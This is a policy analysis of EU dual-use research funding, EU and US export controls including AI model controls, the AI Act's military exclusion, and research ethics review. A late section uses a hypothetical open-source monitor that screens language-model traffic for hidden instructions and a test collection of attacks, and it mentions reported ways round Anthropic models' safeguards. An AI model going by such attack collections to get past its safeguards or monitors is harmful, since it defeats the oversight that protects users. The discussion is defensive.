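In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper with three options for supporting research with dual-use potential. The EU could keep the existing system and connect its civil and defence programmes better, drop the exclusive focus on civil applications in selected parts of the next research programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research.

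In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting the Innovation Council fund dual-use technologies, which Science|Business' *MEPs’ vote reinforces push for a standalone FP10* called a significant shift. This was the first change to the law, and it came sooner than the White Paper had suggested, in the programme already under way. The proposal was part of ReArm Europe, a plan to strengthen European defence by 2030, and also changed several other EU programmes.

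The Parliament's research committee backed the package in September 2025 by 63 votes to 5, with 4 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*, the committee also wanted the EU's "AI factories", large computing centres for training models, to serve defence-related AI. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a deal in November. The Left group tabled an amendment to reject the whole proposal (Council of the EU, 2025), but on 16 December the full Parliament approved the deal by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions.

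According to the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), Horizon Europe may now support civilian applications with military potential "by way of exception", mainly through the Accelerator, but must still advance their civilian use. Civil projects with dual-use results could already qualify, so the main practical change is probably that a start-up can now describe its military market openly.

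The deal also introduced support for innovation in critical defence technologies, which goes well beyond dual use. Only organisations in the EU, Ukraine and the associated countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) can take part, and no other country may control them. British, Swiss and Israeli companies are therefore excluded, although all three countries are associated with Horizon Europe.

A third change allows the EDF to contribute to a project that another EU programme has already supported, as long as the two grants do not cover the same costs. For example, a start-up could use a civil grant to develop a drone's obstacle detector and an EDF grant to test it under jamming.

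The Commission put the new rules into practice on 17 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026). It changed the Innovation Council's work programme so that small companies with dual-use technology can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. The eligible fields include AI and robotics (The Brussels Times, *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*, 2026).

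The Commission also opened a €100 million call for defence companies that want to expand production of equipment including drones, counter-drone systems and missile defences. It is the first EU funding programme to buy shares directly in defence companies. Each company could receive up to €30 million, so the money would cover only three investments of the maximum size, but the Innovation Council expects other investors to add at least three to five times its contribution.

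Thales, Naval Group and Safran gain little directly from these changes, because the Accelerator is for start-ups, small and medium-sized companies and, in exceptional cases, slightly larger ones. A contractor could still buy a start-up that had received a grant, or become its customer.

In October 2026 the Parliament voted 536 to 101 to approve another new programme, AGILE, a €115 million scheme for small companies working on new defence technologies. EU governments still had to give final approval. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026), AGILE will also support projects that adapt civilian technologies for defence and give companies access to testing and certification. A small company with a robustness tool from a civil project could openly apply for AGILE funding to adapt it for military sensors.

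### Proposals for 2028 to 2034

The larger change would come with the next Horizon Europe programme, for 2028 to 2034. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 July, proposes a budget of €175 billion for the programme, which "may support dual-use actions". Its list of general principles omits the exclusive civil focus. The next day, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, confirmed that dual-use projects would be eligible throughout the programme. According to Science|Business, the Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the Innovation Council from the civil-focus rule.

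Defence research would move into a new European Competitiveness Fund but keep a separate budget and rules. According to Ehler and Nica's (2026) *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, the fund's regulation would repeal the one that governs the European Defence Fund. The European Innovation Council would copy DARPA's approach when supporting start-ups in defence and dual-use technology.

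Large contractors have more to gain from the part of the programme that funds joint research. In that part, the European Commission sets aside about €16.9 billion for digital technology and €6.4 billion for the "Resilience and Security, Defence Industry and Space" theme. Large companies could recover up to 70% of their costs. Grants could generally take a technology up to level 8 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, at which a complete system has passed its tests but has not yet been proven in use.

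The Commission's examples of possible flagship projects include a dual-use European ocean observation system, with underwater drones and sensors on aircraft and spacecraft. Its purposes would range from restoring the health of the oceans to maritime security and defence. Under the exclusive civil focus, the partners would have had to leave out defence.

The governments agreed their position in June 2026, except on the budget. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) adds a "dual-use by design" approach to the programme's general principles, an idea that an advisory group had already recommended to the Commission. The governments would also let the Innovation Council support advanced technology with a focus on defence, up to a maximum share of the innovation budget that they have not yet fixed. On the Commission's figures, each percentage point would be worth about €390 million,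 nearly four times the value of the defence call of June 2026.

Christian Ehler, a German conservative, is drafting the Parliament's position on the programme. In his *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), he replaced the sentence about a DARPA-like approach for defence and dual-use start-ups with a reference to an "ARPA"-like approach, in which independent programme managers take risks on new technology. The original sentence is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but does not create obligations, so deleting it would not by itself exclude defence projects. However, Ehler wants the Competitiveness Fund to finance all defence research, according to era.gv.at's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026).

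The research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to one, with 18 abstentions. It asked for a budget of €200 billion, a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on joint research, and protection for the Innovation Council's independence. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports the vote without mentioning dual use, so it is uncertain whether Ehler's deletion survived, and the large majority should not count as support for a civilian programme.

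The full Parliament had probably not voted by early December. The committee's position needed approval at a later session, and the highlights in the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November do not include a vote on Horizon Europe. Talks with the governments can start only once the governments also agree on the overall level of funding.

The table compares the rules in force with the main proposals.

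| Rules or proposal | Dual-use research | Projects purely for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, 2021 | Allowed if the aim is civil | Excluded; EDF only |
| Horizon Europe after the 2025 deal | Openly supported as an exception, mainly in the Accelerator | Investment through the Innovation Council; research in the EDF |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | Allowed throughout the programme | Innovation Council and Competitiveness Fund |
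| Governments' position, 2026 | A general principle of the programme | Innovation Council up to a cap, and Competitiveness Fund |
| Ehler's draft, 2026 | Deletes the reference to dual-use start-ups | Competitiveness Fund only |

### The case for separation

Universities are the main defenders of a civilian programme. In December 2025 seven of their associations published joint amendments to the Commission's text (CESAER, *Proposed joint amendments to the FP10 legal texts*, 2025). They proposed deleting the same sentence about defence start-ups that Ehler later removed. They argued that defence research must stay outside the programme and rely on other funds, though they do not object to the EU paying for it. Neth-ER, which represents Dutch research organisations in Brussels, welcomed the plan to keep defence research within the Competitiveness Fund.

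They are most concerned that dual-use projects could make research less open. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat who is drafting the Parliament's position on implementing the programme, told Science|Business that such projects could bring confidentiality requirements, extra bureaucracy and limits on researchers from outside the EU.

Military funding does not always lead to secrecy, however. DARPA's GARD programme published its tools and datasets so that outsiders could try to break the defences. Civilian research is also becoming more restricted even without dual-use funding. The governments want a separate article on research security, and Ehler wants the EU programme to guard against "undesirable knowledge transfer". The openness argument is therefore stronger against confidential projects than against military funding as such.

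There is already evidence that defence funding affects foreign partners. Besides the limits in the 2025 deal, the European Commission would restrict the Innovation Council's defence activities to countries that join the defence part of the Competitiveness Fund. Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Parliament's defence committee voted 29 to five for a Cypriot member's proposal to exclude Turkey from the defence-related parts of the next programme. The committee only advises on the text.

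Separate calls for defence projects would keep such exclusions from affecting the rest of the programme. If any project could turn out to have a military side, a Turkish or British university may find it harder to know which consortia it can join.

The European University Association, which has more than 900 members and affiliates, makes a similar point about legal certainty. It objects that the governments' text provides for dedicated dual-use calls but also allows dual-use activities everywhere else (EUA, 2026). The association would prefer clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, especially to protect basic research. It also opposes purely defence projects in the Innovation Council, with or without a cap.

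A university might join a project under a general call to develop a robustness tool, only for its industrial partner to propose halfway through that they test the tool on radar images of missile launchers. Under the exclusive civil focus, the university could refuse because the grant doesn't allow the test. Under "dual-use by design", it would need to know whether the grant covers the test, whether its foreign doctoral students may see the images, and whether it may publish the results. A dedicated call could set rules on these points before anyone applied.

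The fourth concern, which Repasi also raises, is academic freedom. Researchers who do not want to work on weapons can ignore calls labelled as defence or dual-use, but they have less choice if military relevance becomes an advantage in ordinary calls. Whether it does depends on how evaluators apply "dual-use by design". A purely civil project on medical images loses nothing if the principle only permits military uses, but researchers will feel pressure to find a military use if proposals score better for having one.

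### The case for ending separation

The Commission, most governments and some members of the Parliament want closer cooperation between civil and defence research, partly to avoid duplication. For example, a civil team may develop a way to requalify delivery drones quickly after each software update while an EDF team works on the same problem for military drones, and the EU pays for both.

The separation explains only part of this waste. An EDF project can already use any method that a civil team has published, as the European Defence Agency's list of open-source tools illustrates. Duplication is more likely with unpublished results, practical know-how and test facilities. The EU can reduce this duplication by paying for a second, openly military stage, without giving up civil projects. The new rule on combining EDF money with other grants and AGILE both do this.

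Supporters also cite security. Eszter Lakos, a Hungarian conservative who sits on the Parliament's research and defence committees, calls dual-use research an "imperative". She argues that whoever wins the technological race will also dominate militarily, and that Europe must catch up with the United States, which has decades of experience with such research.

Europe's need for defence technology does not by itself justify funding it from Horizon Europe. According to Science|Business, the Commission has proposed €131 billion for defence, security and space in the Competitiveness Fund. That is about 16 times the original budget of the European Defence Fund, although it covers much more than research. With that much money proposed elsewhere, the better argument for opening the civil programme is that it would give defence projects access to more people. Many start-ups and university groups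 with useful methods would never apply to a defence fund, but might accept a military partner in a project they already wanted to do. Defenders of separation worry that civil researchers would be drawn into military work in this way.

The third argument is that civilian research reaches the military anyway. Nikos Loutas, NATO's director of innovation, points out that most innovation now comes from civilian companies and researchers, and that the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly and cheaply armies can adapt it. IBM's robustness library, for example, reached the Pentagon's test suite without a joint civil project.

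But if armies can adapt civilian technology quickly and cheaply, they have less need for a civil programme designed around their requirements. Loutas's observation is therefore a good reason to doubt that the exclusive civil focus keeps methods out of weapons, but a weaker reason to spend civil research money on defence. Transparency may be the stronger argument for dual-use projects. If partners test a robustness tool on both runway cameras and missile seekers and report both results, they create a public record of how the technology moves between civil and military use. The present rule discourages this. The benefit is lost, however, if the military half of the project is confidential.

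## What export controls and the EU AI Act cover

Export controls apply regardless of who paid for the work, unlike the conditions on an EU research grant. A company or university may need a licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. But these laws mostly concern movement across borders, and a civilian laboratory in Toulouse that gives a method to a missile manufacturer in Paris is not exporting it.

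### Lists, catch-all rules and licences

Most control lists originate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on one list of military goods and another of dual-use items. Each member has to write the lists into its own law because the arrangement is not a treaty. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block any addition. According to Mondaq, the European Commission called in January 2024 for a way to control items that some members had blocked but others supported. The University of Liège (2025) notes that the EU's 2025 list included such items.

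The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires a licence to export any item in its Annex I. The annex has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and none is AI. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that this version added "certain libraries" under information security. That part of the list mainly covers encryption, so the change would probably affect a robustness library only if it contained encryption functions.

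The list covers software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design or a manual. Exporting it generally needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed product, meaning it is specifically responsible for the performance that put the product on the list. The design of an unusually sensitive array of underwater microphones could qualify, but a general method for testing classifiers probably would not, because the array's sensitivity does not depend on it.

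Items not listed in the annex can still need a licence under catch-all rules. The rule on military end-use applies if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo and the authorities have told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for such a use. Exporters who know that an item is intended for military use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Flanders and Wallonia go further and require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspicion (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Member states can also draw up national control lists and apply one another's, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

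The regulation's definition of military end-use includes building an item into a military product, and using test equipment to develop, produce or maintain one. Software that attacks a targeting camera's classifier in the laboratory might count as test equipment, even though it never becomes part of the weapon. The regulation does not define "equipment", so a cautious exporter would ask the authorities. The rule applies only to embargoed countries, so it could require a licence for a sale to an arms factory in Myanmar but not for the same sale to a factory in Brazil.

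EU law also controls technical assistance, which includds training, advice and passing on working skills. The rule applies if the assistance concerns an item in Annex I and the provider knows, or has been told by the authorities, that the item may be put to one of the catch-all uses. It exempts help for a member state's armed forces and for residents of certain allied countries.

Applicants for a licence must name the end-user, the destination and the intended use. National authorities issue individual licences, which cover one end-user, and global licences, which cover several. Both are usually valid for up to two years. For less sensitive exports to ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, exporters can instead use an EU-wide general authorisation, according to EUR-Lex.

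Products designed or modified for military use are on separate military lists. The Council updated the EU's common military list on 23 February 2026, according to Europalov. Most dual-use items can move freely between member states, but a company normally needs its government's permission to send military items to another member state.

The United States has two sets of rules as well. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items under the EAR, and the State Department controls weapons and technical data about them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's list has much the same categories as the EU's. Items on neither this list nor another agency's are classed as EAR99, and according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, the rules for these also vary by destination. US law goes further than EU law in that showing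 controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident.

### Research exemptions

EU and US export controls both exempt some research, because universities could publish very little if they needed a licence for everything that might interest a foreign army. The EU exemption depends mainly on the aim of the research, and the US exemption mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish.

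In both systems, the lists generally do not apply to information that is already public. In the EU, technology and software are in the public domain if people may pass them on without restriction. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so open-source code normally qualifies.

The EU also exempts basic scientific research. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, which contains the 2025 version of Annex I, defines this as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The proof behind randomised smoothing might meet this definition, but Confiance.ai's work on welds and aerial images would have trouble meeting it, because its purpose was to get AI into industrial products.

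The exemption for basic research covers technology but not software. The annex's note on software exempts programs that are in the public domain or on general sale, but not unpublished code from basic research. If such code matched an entry on the list, its author would need a licence to send it abroad, even if the underlying mathematics was exempt.

A Dutch court interpreted the exemption narrowly in 2013. The virologist Ron Fouchier and his colleagues had made bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, and the government said they needed an export licence to publish their methods. The court agreed, partly because the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without deciding that point. The case concerned a dangerous virus, so it offers only weak guidance for AI, but it shows that a government can treat a journal article as an export.

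Applied work can qualify for the American exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) and the next section exempt technology and software that arise from fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics. The exemption applies only if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and those on the project have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". A project on runway cameras could therefore be exempt in the United States but too applied for the EU's exemption.

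A defence contractor that joins a project usually wants to read papers before publication. The exemption still applies if the contractor only checks that a paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information it supplied. The contractor can also ask for a short delay to protect a patent. The exemption ends if the researchers let the contractor keep results secret, for instance to stop a competitor from using them, and it returns once the restriction is lifted. Without the exemption, the researchers still need a licence only for certain items, destinations or users.

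The ITAR's exemption for fundamental research is narrower. It covers only work at accredited universities in the United States, so research in a contractor's own laboratory does not qualify.

### A robustness library in four steps

Suppose a university team in Toulouse writes a software library that attacks classifiers, trains them to resist the attacks and certifies the result. A French defence contractor is a partner in the project.

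The team begins by posting the code on a public website. Under EU law, making software available online to people outside the EU is an export, so the regulation applies to the upload. But a general robustness library matches no obvious entry in Annex I, and the list does not control public-domain software anyway. The catch-all rule would matter only if the team knew of a military user in an embargoed country, or the authorities had warned it about one. If an American university posted the same code, the code would count as "published" and fall outside the EAR, which still cover some published encryption software and published files that machines can use to produce guns.

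The contractor then tunes the library on recordings from its naval sonar, adapting the attacks and thresholds to underwater noise. The tuned version is unpublished, so the exemption for public software does not cover it. The dual-use lists include sonar, as Global Sanctions notes, and Annex I covers some programs that process signals from towed microphone arrays in real time. If the contractor has modified the library specially for a military sonar, the military list probably applies instead, and the contractor would normally need permission to share it even with a German partner. The recordings may also be controlled. In the United States, the fundamental research exemption would not cover controlled recordings that the contractor brought into the project.

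The contractor needs no export licence to tune the library in France and use it on a French ship, so export law does not regulate the step that turns a civilian method into a military one.

Next, the researchers spend a week with the contractor's engineers, explaining which attacks expose real weaknesses and which trust scores are misleading. Everyone is based in France, so the EU rule on technical assistance does not apply. If the engineers worked for a subsidiary in Brazil, the researchers would need a licence only if the lesson concerned a listed item and one of the catch-all uses. A lesson about the public library meets neither condition. But describing listed technology from the sonar version on a call to Brazil would itself be an export.

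The ITAR are much stricter about teaching. Americans who help foreign engineers develop a military product provide a "defense service" and generally need the State Department's approval, even if everything they explain is public. An American university could therefore give a French contractor the library without approval, but might need it to show the contractor's engineers how to use the library on a naval sonar.

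Finally, a foreign doctoral student joins the team in Toulouse. The team can share the public library with anyone. For the sonar version, the EU rules depend on where the student lives rather than on nationality. Explaining it to a resident of a non-EU country who is in the EU temporarily can count as technical assistance, but this is controlled only if the catch-all conditions are also met. They are more likely to be met for a student from Myanmar than for one from Brazil, because Myanmar is under an arms embargo. It is debatable whether someone who spends four years in Toulouse is still a resident of Myanmar. If the student takes the files back to their home country on a laptop, the ordinary export rules apply.

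If the EAR covered the sonar version's source code, showing it to the Brazilian student at an American university would be a deemed export to Brazil. The university would need to find out how the Commerce Department classifies the code and whether that classification requires a licence for Brazil.

### Controls on AI models and know-how

AI methods are difficult to define on a control list because the same method has so many uses. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, rates how easily one state can tell whether another is using the ingredients of a large AI model for civilian or military purposes. The rating is very low for algorithms, low for data, and low to medium for computing power. Robustness methods are algorithms, so they are in the group that is hardest to control by purpose. This helps explain why the US has focused mainly on controlling advanced chips, which are also easier to count.

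In January 2025 the US government also tried to control models. Its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry, 4E091, for model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights were public. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. According to Perkins Coie, BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance and required a licence for every destination. King & Spalding add that the rule would have applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

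The entry would have had little effect on military autonomy. Training a classifier to recognise tanks takes only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, and anyone could still have adapted an open-weight model for an army.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that it never did. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, indicated that the government also opposed export controls on open-weight models, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports. The entry formally remained until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The new rule concentrates on computing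 power, requiring a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

The government can still restrict a particular model without a list entry. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department withdrew the order on 30 June (both dates are from Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

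Anthropic believed the government was concerned about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chips, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts a model on its servers and gets a reply. The episode shows that weak safeguards can bring a model under export control, and that such an order can lock a company's foreign safety researchers out of the model they are supposed to fix.

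Supporters of controls argue that powerful models can give hostile users the kind of help the rules were written to prevent. Just Security says leading models can probably already generate technical information that the ITAR and EAR control. It adds that both sets of rules are designed around separate transfers between known parties and are a poor fit for a model that answers unlimited questions from anonymous users.

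Khawam argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. The same is true of a published robustness library, which is also far smaller and easier to copy than model weights.

Another objection is that controls can obstruct safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen if a laboratory had to keep foreign experts away from its tests of dangerous knowledge. The argument is weaker for ordinary robustness research, because researchers can share most of it freely by publishing it.

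Governments may start controlling models again. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the US seemed certain to place trade restrictions on some Chinese technology companies, and that China was considering export restrictions on its own AI, including open-weight models. These plans are meant to protect an industrial lead as well as security, and they concern whole models more than methods for testing them.

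### The AI Act's military exclusion

Unlike export controls, which depend on where an item goes, the EU's AI Act depends on what an AI system is for. The Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems that public bodies or companies, including defence contractors, sell, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main reasons given in its introduction are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

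The word "exclusively" matters most for companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. For example, both ports and navies might buy a camera system that detects small boats.

| What happens to the system | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only for military use | No |
| The company sells the same system to ports and navies | Yes, though not to a navy's military use of it |
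| The company sells it to ports, and a navy later adapts one for a warship | Yes for the sale to ports, no for the navy's use |
| The company sells it to a navy, which lends it to civilian rescuers | Yes, from the time the rescuers use it |

A system sold to both civilian and military customers is high-risk only if it has a use the Act specifies, such as sorting job applications or acting as a safety component in certain products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A contractor can avoid these duties for its military customers by making a separate military version. It can still test that version with the methods it developed to make the civilian one comply.

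The Act therefore gives contractors a commercial reason to invest in robustness research, one of the purposes of CSIA, but does not require them to use the results in weapons. A missile's target recogniser may have to meet military standards and comply with the laws of war, but the AI Act sets no requirements for it.

The Toulouse team would also have few duties under the Act. The Act excludes AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product goes on sale. A software library often doesn't count as an AI system. Companies that supply tools for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information it needs, but those that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

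The military exclusion only partly covers general-purpose models, because its wording refers to AI systems and not models. A company that puts a language model on the EU market for both civilian and military use must still meet the obligations for general-purpose models that took effect in August 2025, including technical documentation.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. The later dates probably apply now, since the Parliament and the governments both supported a delay. This would give contractors more time to prepare their civilian products. Purely military systems remain outside the Act.

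## Research ethics review, university civil clauses and licence terms

Neither export law nor the AI Act prevents a French contractor from putting a civilian safety method into a French weapon. Universities, research funders and project partners can still set their own conditions.

Suppose a university, an airport operator and a defence contractor build an open-source monitor for language models. The monitor reads all of a model's inputs and outputs and scores each exchange for signs of trouble, such as an instruction hidden in a document or an answer that no source supports. If the score is too high, it stops the model or alerts a person. The partners also collect several thousand attacks to test the monitor. The airport operator wants it for a chatbot that answers technicians' questions. The contractor could later use it in a system that recommends targets to officers.

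### Review of dangerous research in biology

Biologists have the longest experience of screening research for possible misuse, and the American rules are the best known. A US policy on dual-use research of concern was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House told its science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

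The new policy lists seven outcomes, which closely follow the criteria that a US advisory board drew up in 2007:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

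The government no longer funds research that aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get money after a review:

1. The lead researcher compares the proposal with the list and confirms the result in writing.
2. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to weigh its risks and benefits.
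3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan can include better cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory, and a warning to journals before the researcher submits a paper.
4. A single independent board for the whole government reviews the case, if possible within 90 days, and advises the agency.
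5. The committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The first step relies on researchers to recognise problems in their own work. The board may therefore audit up to 25% of the declarations with no reported problems, and researchers who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The controls on publication are weaker. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky manuscripts, but does not require it. Restrictions on publishing the bird flu experiments that led to the Dutch export case lasted only a few months and ended after the researchers revised their article, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount.

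The system is not yet fully in operation, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their guidance. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that research that the National Institutes of Health paused in June 2025 remains suspended in the meantime.

The monitor would not need this review because it involves no biological agent. Even in biology, the policy prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

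### Extending the review to generative AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt the seven biological categories to generative AI. They replace weakening a vaccine with outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking programs, and evading detection with unpredictable behaviour that developers cannot reliably control. They replace a wider range of hosts with a wider range of attackers, since cheap models let individuals do what once took an organisation.

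They want developers to publish test results with each model. They also want to divide responsibility among everyone involved, from the people who choose the training data to the final user, because they think it unreasonable to hold researchers liable for everything others might do with a system.

The monitor would probably pass the screen. It is a countermeasure, so it does the opposite of what the second category describes, and it makes a model's behaviour easier to control. The screen is meant to catch findings that give someone a new power to do harm, which the monitor alone does not. Reviewers could also easily name its benefits and would consider the military harm remote. If the monitor does contribute to harm in war, it will be because it works as intended, and none of the seven categories covers that.

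The collection of attacks is different, because it shows how to get past safeguards. Reviewers might ask the partners to share it only with people they have vetted. This would keep it from criminals, but also from independent researchers who want to check the monitor. The contractor, as a member of the project, would still have it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other weaknesses in such reviews. Earlier American guidance asked biologists to imagine "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen types of damage, a task that proved better suited to lawyers than to scientists. Experts also disagree about risks and benefits, so either side can slant the comparison. The most serious problem is that the reviews depend on public funding, while private companies pay for most generative AI. This is less of a problem for largely state-funded projects like Confiance.ai, where the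 French state could have made a review a condition of funding.

### The Human Brain Project's opinion

The Human Brain Project tried a broader kind of review. It ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €400 million from the EU and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers, some of whom worked on robotics and on computers modelled on the brain. Its funding rules required it to focus exclusively on civil applications. The project's ethics group considered this requirement too narrow, and in December 2018 it published an opinion on "responsible dual use".

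*The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the reasoning behind the opinion. It argues that a simple division between civil and military can hide which uses are objectionable, and that regulators should look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the armed forces. For example, a hospital's brain scanner and a police force's lie detector are both civilian, but the lie detector may worry people more than many military devices do.

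According to *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020), the opinion counts research for use in these four areas as "of concern" if its uses could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if the researchers did the work "without responsible regard to such potential uses". A harmless finding can therefore be of concern if the team never considered who might use it.

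Under this approach, the monitor would not pass review automatically. The partners would have to discuss whether a censor could set it to flag political criticism, whether an intelligence service could use it to watch its own analysts, and whether it would lead officers to trust a targeting system too much. The opinion sets no threshold for when the answers should stop a project, and it accepts that people will disagree about what is concerning.

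The opinion also recommended that the EU judge research by more than the researchers' aims and intentions, which are the basis of the European Commission's civil-focus test. It called for an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential uses in the four areas.

The project created a working group to put the opinion into practice. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes how each part of the project appointed a researcher, engineer or manager to write a one-page annual report on ethical issues, including possible misuse. The group met every two months for about an hour, usually with about 15 people attending.

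Some of the representatives surveyed their colleagues, who often took "dual use" to mean military use and replied that their research had none. Others said that anything could be misused. Workshops for about 20 people worked better. In these, young scientists confidentially discussed fictional scenarios that the ethics group and laboratory members had loosely based on the laboratory's own research. Ulnicane and colleagues report that the teams involved then changed how they described the implications of their work. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers reporting it took part in the programme, and a team can describe a risk better without reducing it.

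According to Research Professional News, the ethics group also saw a conflict with open science, which the group said makes it hard to manage how others apply brain research. An open-source monitor presents the same difficulty because its developers can't choose who uses it.

### SIPRI's proposals

In their 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues recommend "responsible innovation", in which researchers look for risks early and change the design or release of their work to reduce them. They consulted more than 200 experts over three years.

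The report found that large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse, but that scholars usually have to approach it themselves. Many don't, especially junior ones, even when they have a duty to. Careers depend on publishing, and delaying a paper does not help a scholar get promoted. The report suggests making responsible practice a criterion for promotion. It also calls for governments to pay for independent testing that small companies could not afford.

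The report describes several options for risky research that fall between full publication and secrecy. Authors can leave out sensitive details, release a less capable version, or ask peer reviewers about possible harm. The partners in the monitor project could publish the software without the attacks, or with only the oldest ones.

Boulanin and colleagues also advise researchers to choose partners who will not pass on sensitive parts of the work. A defence contractor would fit this description well, since it has guards, security-cleared staff and long experience of keeping secrets. The advice protects against leaks, but not against the partner's own use of the results.

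The report says that responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of the risks it discusses. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes mainly from companies' own accounts of their success in catching misuse. The report also expresses doubt that voluntary efforts are enough, because a company that takes its time may lose to a faster competitor. It therefore calls for governments to set minimum standards.

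### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause is a commitment by a university, usually in its statutes, to do research only for civil or peaceful purposes. Several German universities have one. A clause that rules out military purposes would probably allow the monitor, since the shared work is for an airport, but one that rules out cooperation with arms manufacturers would not. Neither kind binds the contractor once it has the finished software.

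On 1 August 2024, Bavaria banned civil clauses, which restrict university research to civil uses. Its university law now explicitly allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies as well.

Supporters of Bavaria's ban on civil clauses said that it protects academic freedom. One speaker in a state parliament debate (Bayerischer Landtag, 2024) argued that a university with a civil clause restricts its own freedom to do research, and noted that the German association of university professors had called these clauses unconstitutional in 2014. Opponents replied that academic freedom includes choosing partners and setting ethical limits. A trade union and many other applicants took this argument to the state's constitutional court.

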